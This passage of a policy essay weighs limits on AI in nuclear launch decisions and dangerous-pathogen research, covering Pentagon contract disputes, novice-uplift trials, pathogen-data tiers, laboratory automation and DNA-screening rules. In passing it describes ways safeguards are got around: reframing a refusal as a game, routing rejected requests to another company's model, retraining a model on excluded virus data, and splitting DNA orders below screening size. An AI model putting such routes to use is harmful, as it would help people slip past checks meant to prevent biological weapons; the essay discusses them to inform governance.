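The Senate committee tries to be more exact in its bill with "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines as the ability to understand, supervise and stop a system. But the bill requires the ability to stop the system only "when appropriate given system design", so a weapon that nobody can stop could meet the standard because an engineer designed it that way. Gillibrand's list is more practical. The responsible person would need training in how the system fails, access to the basis for its important outputs, the "practical ability" to override it, and a procedure for reporting doubts to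 superiors. But she requires access to the basis for outputs only as far as is technically feasible, which exempts the models that people understand least.

Real human control in a nuclear command post would take more than these texts require. The person deciding would need at least one source of evidence that no AI had processed, such as the raw satellite picture that Petrov's crew could look at in 1983. Waiting would have to be one of the options. If the person did nothing, or communications failed, the system would have to do nothing as well. Officers would also need to know that refusing in good faith would not end their careers.

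Without such conditions, approval becomes a formality, even though it may still comply with the written rule. An officer who must confirm 120 targets in an hour has 30 seconds for each. If software prepares three options and all of them involve nuclear weapons, whichever one the president picks will be a nuclear strike. A general who reassures the president may have read a summary from the same model, so the second opinion may not be independent. In each case the records would show that a human decided. Automation bias makes all this worse, but even a careful person without it would have little basis for refusing.

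Unlike the risk of an accidental launch, this can be measured. A command could secretly plant wrong recommendations in its exercises and count how often people accept them. If it planted 60 and people rejected every one, it could be about 95% confident that they accept fewer than one in twenty (3 ÷ 60) in those conditions. That rate could still be too high for launch decisions, and people may behave differently in a war. Still, the test would show whether people actually check the recommendations or just approve them. The Senate committee's bill would fund something similar. Section 1649 would require an assessment of how AI affects soldiers' skills and judgment, including whether they rely on it too much, and would allow controlled experiments that compare people working with and without it. Nuclear crews would be a good group to include.

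The same bill would create a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The idea is very good, but the scope clause described earlier would probably exclude a warning model. If a trained model produced a false alarm like the one in June 1980, the Pentagon would have no duty under this section to record it.

### Suppliers that refuse, and "any lawful use"

Companies that sell AI models can impose limits, as governments can. They write conditions into their contracts and train the models to refuse certain requests, and either measure could keep a model out of nuclear work before any law did. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to end such contract conditions.

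On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military deploy their models for "any lawful use". In his strategy memorandum that day, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend. That month Hegseth also said the Pentagon wanted models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS.

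The Pentagon wanted to change its contract with Anthropic to remove safeguards against using the company's models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March. Neither safeguard was specifically about nuclear weapons, but the first would presumably have covered a nuclear weapon that chose and attacked its own targets.

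Hegseth's side has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president who sets a bad nuclear policy, but they have no such power over a company. A commander cannot depend on software that may refuse to answer, or that its maker may withdraw, in the middle of a crisis. If a warning system contained such a model, the supplier's veto would itself be a danger. Foreign governments also cannot rely on a rule that varies from one contract to the next.

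The argument for letting suppliers refuse is that they often know better than the buyer how their models fail, and that they can act years before Congress. A company that believes its model is too unreliable to advise on nuclear strikes would be irresponsible to sell it for that purpose, just as an aircraft manufacturer would be irresponsible to certify a plane for conditions in which it expects the plane to crash.

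Both arguments support keeping commercial language models away from nuclear decisions, but limits set by suppliers offer weak protection. The supplier usually cannot see what a customer does on a secret network, and a user can get around a refusal by presenting the question as a game, as in Touchent's experiment. The buyer can also switch suppliers. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to bring in models from several companies, so one refusal might cause only a delay. A military can also run a model that anyone can download, in which case no supplier is in a position to object.

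The "any lawful use" policy also makes the exact wording of the law more important, because it lets a contractor refuse to help automate a launch only if automating it is illegal. Section 1638 is only a statement of policy, and the 2024 framework may no longer be in force. If Congress enacted a prohibition, a contractor could refuse on grounds the Pentagon has already agreed to accept, but only for the functions the statute names. The Senate committee's June wording would cover the decision to launch but probably not the advice that comes before it.

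## Deciding whether AI should be barred from work on dangerous pathogens

A ban on AI in pathogen work could be meant to prevent any of three things. An AI model might help an unskilled person make a known pathogen, or help an expert design one worse than anything in nature. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, might also run laboratory work themselves and do something dangerous before anyone notices.

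The simplest ban, no AI in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, would deal with AI agents and restrict some of the experts, but it wouldn't affect unskilled people, who don't work in such laboratories. To stop them, a rule has to limit what models will tell anyone or what DNA companies will sell.

### Unskilled people with a chatbot

The best evidence on amateurs comes from a trial near Boston in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in an equipped biosafety level 2 laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The rest had only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the steps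 for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

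This is weak reassurance. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

In the control group, five near-beginners finished the core tasks without AI. This suggests that inexperience is an unreliable barrier, but not that one amateur in fifteen could make a dangerous virus. The participants had a stocked laboratory and simplified tasks, and they never had to join the steps into one project. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the American biosecurity group SecureBio, make the same argument about inexperience at length in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, saying that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on about 60 years of combined experience, which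 has some value as evidence, rather than on measurements.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back through the participants' notebooks and chats and found that the trial's result was partly due to the models often giving wrong advice. The obvious explanation had been a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only by doing the work. For one task, the original count had 56 people with AI choosing the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeding. In fact only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. The 29 were probably the more careful participants, and the others might have done worse even with good advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes seen in the trial, so a repeat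 could well find a larger effect.

AI already makes novices much better at biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of those using AI reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

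Virology tests support the same conclusion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3, now long out of date, outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a test score shows that a model can answer the questions, and a novice still has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and do the work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is about this difference between what the tests measure and an estimate of actual danger.

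Most other trials are too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the trials conducted since 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work.

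| Trial | People | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning exercise, AI plus web against web alone | No significant difference (P = 0.64) |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Three groups, several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of a benefit |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices | Laboratory pilot | Leaned towards AI, but too few people to tell |
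| Zhang | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a safety report which found that several leading companies had added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. That is a much lower bar than finding that the models do help, and companies would settle for it because none of the trials is large enough to rule out such help. Anthropic analyses the production of already known weapons as a separate threat, and its defences include filters that check conversations in real time.

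### Experts and new designs

Experts need less help than novices and are better at spotting wrong answers, so AI could give them a dangerous level of capability first. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. They earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with the internet alone, though even the best plan was not fully workable. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in a laboratory. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urges researchers to start piloting studies of how much AI helps experts now, and warns that such studies will be substantially harder to design.

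The known cases of suspicious use also involve trained people. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which its models could have supported biological weapons work. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the five cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing significant research with both peaceful and military uses and routinely evading its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), none of the biology cases involved its most capable models.

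One scientist asked for help with a grant application to study how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, could spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic conceded that such work could "certainly" lead to better vaccines, according to a news story carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names partly because it was unsure what the scientists were trying to do. A vaccine group and a weapons programme could submit the same application, so a rule based only on the request will lead to some wrong decisions.

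AI can also propose new genomes. King, Driscoll and colleagues, in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used two versions of the Evo model to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The results circulated in 2025 and were published in Science in August 2026. The team managed to make 285 of the designs, and 16 of those worked, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some killed bacteria better than the natural phage used as the template.

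Designing a human pathogen this way would be much harder. The template is one of the simplest viruses known, and a laboratory can safely test hundreds of phages on bacteria, but there is no comparable way to find out whether a new virus would spread among people. King and colleagues kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, Kovac quotes Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who call this commendable but say that someone could partly undo it by training the model further on pathogen data. They say how easy that would be is an open question.

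In a spring 2026 review of biological design tools, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reported that the models still struggle to predict what mutations do to a virus. Someone trying to make a pathogen worse would need that prediction, as would someone trying to anticipate the next variant.

### Agents that run the laboratory

The novices in these studies limited the results because they asked poor questions and lacked practice at laboratory work. An AI agent connected to laboratory robots has neither problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, notes that the extra software which turns a model into an agent can make it more capable than the bare model. This software can also produce help that the bare model's restrictions would have blocked.

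There is some evidence that models can improve laboratory techniques as well as describe them. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a routine procedure 79 times as efficient, though this was only one procedure and a harmless one. There is much less evidence on whether agents would cause an accident or carry out a malicious order in a pathogen laboratory. Some of the experts Bettelheim and Owens describe would prefer specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which answer a question and then stop.

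Even so, a hard limit makes most sense for the agents. Unlike a nuclear launch decision, experiments on pathogens take days or weeks, so waiting an hour for a scientist to approve the next one barely delays the work, and the scientist has time to refuse. A rule that no AI agent may start an experiment with a dangerous pathogen until a qualified person has approved it would sacrifice very little, even if the danger turns out to be small.

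### What a ban would cost

The drawbacks of a ban depend mostly on how much it covers. A broad ban would prohibit any use of AI in work on dangerous pathogens, including work done on a computer.

Barring AI from work on dangerous pathogens would hurt vaccine development. Health authorities choose the strains for influenza vaccines months before the season starts, and better forecasts of how the virus will change would mean fewer bad matches. However, Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers who list predicting how pathogens evolve among the skills that people might misuse. A ban would also remove tools for designing diagnostic tests and treatments. According to NTI, researchers have used a protein design tool to make molecules that bind their targets as tightly as therapeutic antibodies do, and such molecules can both detect and block a pathogen.

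Outbreak surveillance might be the most foolish use of AI to give up. In December 2019 the automated service HealthMap flagged reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan at about the same time as human experts. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues that AI is changing how public-health workers build surveillance systems, which have to keep pace with what AI lets an attacker do.

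The treatments at stake include AI-designed phages for drug-resistant infections. These infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States, according to official figures cited by Kovac. A mixture of the AI-designed phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. Several distinct phages in one treatment would be harder for bacteria to resist than a single one.

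Most of this work happens outside high-containment laboratories. Surveillance relies on news reports and genetic sequences, and phages don't infect people. A ban limited to those laboratories would allow nearly all of it and would mainly slow the testing of vaccines and drugs against live viruses.

Suppose the broad ban caused 100,000 deaths a year worldwide by delaying treatments and vaccines, and that an engineered pandemic would kill 20 million people. The ban would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than half a percentage point (100,000 ÷ 20,000,000). If the pandemic would kill two billion, the threshold would be 0.005 of a percentage point. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so people who fear human extinction and people who work on ordinary disease can read the same trials and disagree completely about the ban.

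### Objections to a ban

Critics say that restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers, because vaccine researchers would obey them and terrorists wouldn't. This objection is strong against a ban on AI in laboratories but weaker against limits on what commercial models will do, because attackers would meet the same refusals as everyone else and developers could give approved scientists wider access. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state programme mostly has to be deterred. A state can train its own model, or do without one, as the Soviet Union did when it built a huge biological weapons programme.

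Some critics doubt that a new limit is needed. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, from the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports that quite a few scientists think existing measures are enough. But in a survey of more than 100 national-security specialists cited by Bettelheim and Owens, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. These are opinions, and the laboratory trials don't yet support either side firmly.

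Openly available models are a harder problem because once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it or make it refuse. Even when a closed model refuses, the user may turn to another model. In one of Anthropic's five cases, researchers used a platform that automatically passed rejected requests to another company's model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

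Developers sometimes justify further releases by comparing a new model's risks with those of existing models. Reflection, an AI company, tested whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, would. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, that its result was not statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

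Comparing each model with its rivals is reasonable for a single release, but when every developer does it, large increases in risk can go unnoticed. If each new model gives a novice 20% more help than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, yet ten releases multiply the help about sixfold (1.2¹⁰). A fixed limit wouldn't drift in this way, though it would still fail wherever a developer ignored it. It would mostly provide extra time, which would be of much value only if governments used it to improve DNA screening and stockpile vaccines.

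The strongest objection to an AI ban is that governments could ban the dangerous research itself. The 2011 bird flu experiments needed no AI, so a ban on AI would have left them legal. A modified virus is just as dangerous whether a person or a model thought of the change. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, finds gaps in the US federal rules for risky research as well as in those for AI, so there is plenty to fix before adding an AI rule.

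Supporters of an AI limit reply that a ban on experiments binds people who run recognised laboratories, not amateurs. They add that it takes effect late, because a model can produce a dangerous design before there is any experiment to forbid. Both replies are correct, but they support limits on models and on DNA orders, not keeping AI out of a well-run laboratory whose experiments are already legal and safe.

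| Rule | Amateur with a chatbot | Expert designing something worse | Agent running experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in high-containment laboratories | No effect | Stops those who work there and obey | Stops it there |
| Limits on what models will do for anyone | Helps, until open models catch up | Helps a little, at a cost to honest experts | Helps if the limit covers the whole agent |
| Ban on the dangerous experiments | Little effect | Stops those who obey, with or without AI | Stops it where people enforce the ban |

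### Nine governments and thousands of laboratories

The case for keeping AI out of the launch decision doesn't apply to biology. A nuclear ban could in principle bind everyone who matters, because only nine governments would have to obey it and none of them wants to start a nuclear war by accident. A biological ban would have to bind thousands of laboratories and companies, many of which use AI every day for harmless work, and the people it most needs to stop are those who want to do harm. If 5,000 laboratories each had a 99.9% chance of obeying, about five would still break the rule. Since a biological ban can only reduce the risk, governments have to weigh that reduction against the ban's drawbacks.

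Biology also has no single decision, like the order to launch, that a rule could reserve for a human. A pathogen can result from months of reading, design, purchases and failed attempts, and AI could contribute to any of it. The nearest equivalents to a launch order are the point where a company makes the DNA and the point where someone begins an experiment on a dangerous organism.

The Asilomar Principles reflect this difference. They include a nuclear ban but no biological counterpart, and Berke and colleagues ask only that AI reinforce the barriers against weapons and that research become safer and more secure. An absolute rule for all biological research couldn't sensibly go much further, but this is too lenient for agents in high-containment laboratories. Fairly few places would have to comply there, a person can be made responsible for each experiment, and approval takes an hour.

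## Writing a biological limit: data, models, laboratories and DNA orders

A limit on AI in pathogen work can apply to the data that train a model, the model itself, the laboratory, or the company that makes the DNA. Different people control each, from virologists who publish measurements to firms that ship DNA. A government can also forbid the most dangerous experiments, whether a person or an AI designs them. The United States has mostly relied on that approach and on DNA screening, and has put few limits on data, models or laboratory robots.

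### Pathogen data kept out of training

A model trained on little data about human viruses is worse at predicting what they will do. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3, a protein design model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, the larger successor to Evo, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

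An exclusion like this binds only the developer who chooses it. To see whether others could undo it, some of Bloomfield's colleagues trained Evo 2 further on human-infecting viruses (110 of them, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). The model became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity, though its ability was still modest. The experiment supports the theory that the data matter, but also suggests that leaving them out of one open model achieves little while anybody can download the data and add them back.

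Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to restrict the data at the source. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name.

| Level | Data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | Anyone |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose downloads the provider logs and limits |
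| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Users with approval for a specific use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would bring their code to a secure computing environment and take out only results that had passed a check. They could not take out a model trained there on the most hazardous data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would bind company scientists as well as government grantees. Researchers would classify their data before collecting any and could appeal adverse rulings. A related article in Science, *Biological data governance in an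 age of AI* (2026), adds that governments should regularly reassess the restrictions. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, although Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed data controls in general.

The levels would apply only to new data, because no rule can recall the virus sequences that are already public. This matters less if the dangerous abilities come from functional data, which measure how a mutation changes a virus's spread or severity. Such data are expensive to produce, and laboratories will produce much more. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the scheme if this worked broadly. The proposal depends heavily on whether it does, and so far there is little evidence either way.

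### Access to design tools

A developer can keep a design tool on its own computers and let users send it requests rather than download it. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort tools into four levels of risk and would allow full open release only at the lowest. At the other three, users would have to show that they are legitimate. The checks could be lighter for people who only send requests, because the developer can watch what they do and cut them off. Similarly, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the trained model.

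The rule would apply to developers and the platforms that host their tools, but compliance is currently voluntary. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders could offer free computing to developers who manage access properly. This might work well for university groups, which often cannot afford to host a model themselves.

Many AI-enabled biological tools are already open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 such tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives figures that appear to come from the same analysis: 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open. The analysts examined 57 leading tools in detail, so about 13 had high potential for misuse and 8 of those were fully open. With only eight tools, someone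 could ask each developer to restrict the next version, but the current versions will stay in circulation. Another survey in the same report found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

Carter and Butchello point out that if developers withhold a trained model but publish its code and training data, a competent user with enough computing power can train an equivalent. Withholding the model therefore offers protection only as long as training remains expensive.

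Laws aimed at the largest AI models mostly don't cover biological design tools. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, training Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 40 billion parameters × 9 trillion units of DNA), so the threshold is nearly fifty times higher. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have included Evo 2, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Regulators who want to restrict design tools would do better to test what the tools can do than to count operations, since a small model trained on the right data may be more dangerous than a large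 one.

### AI at the controls of a laboratory

AI models can already operate laboratory equipment. In tests described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that a robot used to assemble DNA, and the BioMARS system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. These were ordinary tasks. The simplest way to keep such systems away from pandemic pathogens is to ban AI from controlling equipment in high-containment laboratories.

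Responsibility for obeying this limit is the easiest to assign, because it would fall on the laboratory's operator. The world has fewer than a hundred level 4 laboratories, and their governments know where they are, but there are far more level 3 laboratories.

Drafting the ban is harder. High-containment laboratories rely on automatic ventilation controls, and a ban that covered them would make the building less safe. The ban should also allow software that detects leaks or failing filters. But the word "control" could permit a dangerous arrangement. If an AI agent writes the whole script and a technician presses "start", the operator can argue that a person controlled the equipment.

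Better wording would bar any AI agent from starting, changing or resuming an experiment with a dangerous pathogen until a named, qualified person had approved those particular steps. It would also bar AI from switching off alarms, locks or ventilation. Approval could still become a formality if one scientist had to sign forty protocols a day, so the operator should limit how many each person reviews.

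This rule would not cover someone who grows a dangerous organism in a low-containment laboratory, whether through ignorance or to avoid the rule. It should therefore apply to work with dangerous pathogens in any laboratory, as well as to work in high-containment laboratories. The American policy of July 2026 on dangerous research contains no rule about AI operating equipment, but one would be easy to add.

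### Screening DNA orders

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA, 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research. In June, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) had sent a letter asking whether the policy existed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers.

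To be approved, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The previous framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. A researcher can lose up to five years of federal funding for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution. The duties take effect in stages, and fully in October 2027.

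*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science, quotes scientists who welcome the policy but see gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order among several suppliers in pieces too short to trigger screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use and only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. She adds that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

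AI also complicates screening software, which has usually looked for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. A design tool can rewrite a harmful protein so that the resemblance is slight. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a test of four screening programs, all already updated to handle AI designs, on AI-rewritten proteins cut into fragments. Two could robustly detect fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after further upgrades. These results are encouraging, but the test used variants of known proteins. A harmful protein with no known relative would be much harder to detect.

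Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept, puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company could use the mark to recognise where a design came from. But anyone with a full copy of an open tool can remove the marking, so a missing mark would prove nothing about a design's origin.

The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, deal with screening, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law covering every supplier. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders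 of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, also signed, so the support doesn't come only from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in a control that falls on another industry. Manufacturers that already screen have to compete with firms that save money by not screening.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules might also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep their access to the American market.

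### Banning the experiment

The May 2025 order also told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern such as China and to suspend such work elsewhere until they had a permanent policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, stopped considering new grants for such research two days later, according to Reason (2025), an American magazine. The U.S. Government issued the permanent rules on 20 July 2026 in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the following week, said the agency was working with other agencies to carry them out. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and the suspension continues in the meantime.

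The policy prohibits federal funding for any experiment that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Research that might meet this definition can go ahead if a new national review body finds that it does not.

These rules apply whether or not a scientist uses AI. The ban covers experiments to build a dangerous virus designed on a computer, but it covers the design work itself only if a country, institution or person of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration will have a White House group monitor developments in AI and biology rather than forbid AI in hazardous projects.

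Exempting computation makes sense only if DNA screening works for everyone, and at present it doesn't. Most computation is harmless, which is a reasonable argument for the exemption, but a finished design can reach someone outside the federal system, who could build it without breaking the policy.

Like the screening policy, the ban depends on federal money. Institutions that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Even a university with federal grants could apparently pay for a prohibited experiment with private money if it reported the work each year, though this might hurt its future funding. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation.

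The review body also has a weakness, because the agencies that fund the research will set it up. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the people who judge risky research should not also fund it. Reason reports that moving oversight outside the funding department would require Congress to act.

### Lists of agents and descriptions of danger

Each of these limits must define what counts as dangerous, by naming the pathogens or by describing the harm. The July policy moves American funding rules from naming pathogens to describing harm, but the Federal Select Agent Program still uses a list. Anyone in the United States who holds a listed pathogen or toxin must register with that programme, regardless of who funds the work.

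A technician can check a list in a minute, and a prosecutor can prove a breach. But a list can't cover a danger nobody has identified, so one written in 2019 would have missed the virus that causes COVID-19. A description of harm would cover such a virus as soon as someone recognised the danger, but it requires scientists to predict the results of experiments they haven't done. Under the July policy, an outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and two honest committees could easily disagree about whether an outcome meets that standard.

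Sometimes neither method works in advance. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, so it would not have been on a list of human pathogens, and the researchers had not expected the result. When federally funded work produces a result like this, the July policy sensibly requires the scientist to stop immediately and notify the authorities within 24 hours.

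| Situation | Definition by list | Definition by function |
|---|---|---|
| Newly discovered virus | Misses it until someone updates the list | Covers it once experts see the danger |
| Known toxin that AI has rewritten | May miss it | Covers it if someone can tell what it does |
| Weakened vaccine strain of a listed virus | May restrict it needlessly | Leaves it alone |
| Harmless virus that an experiment unexpectedly makes dangerous | Misses it | Covers it only after the result |

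Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules for asking scientists whether an outcome is "reasonably anticipated", a test they consider too vague, but they use the same phrase to define all their restricted data levels. They do, however, want the Pathogen Data Board to replace it with named virus families, types of data and quantities. That is probably the best arrangement for the other limits too. Experts would use a description of harm to decide what goes on the list, laboratories and suppliers would work from the list, and the experts would revise it often. The November screening policy similarly has NIST maintain both a list of dangerous sequences and an algorithm for recognising them.

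### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

Pathogen law in these places mostly predates the current worries about AI, and unlike the American funding rules, it generally applies regardless of who funds the work. EU directives sort biological agents into four risk groups, prescribe how laboratories must contain them, and require users of genetically modified microbes to assess the risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists biological weapons among those risks. But the Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so it may not cover many design tools. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make DNA screening compulsory.

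In the United Kingdom, a 2001 anti-terrorism law requires laboratories to tell the Home Office before they keep or use listed pathogens and toxins, and the police can demand better security. The government's 2024 DNA screening guidance was voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, but it relies on developers agreeing to the tests.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, classifies biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do medium- or high-risk research, and they must register it or get approval. These rules would cover private companies that the American funding ban does not. China's AI safety framework warns that models could spread knowledge of biological weapons, but it is guidance and has no penalties of its own.

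None of these laws sets a hard limit on what a biological model may be able to do. Limits on capability suit biology best, but governments have written very few of them. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern in a survey of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law. Prohibitions dealt with what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do, and only the EU placed a binding duty on any developer to evaluate its model.

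### What developers refuse

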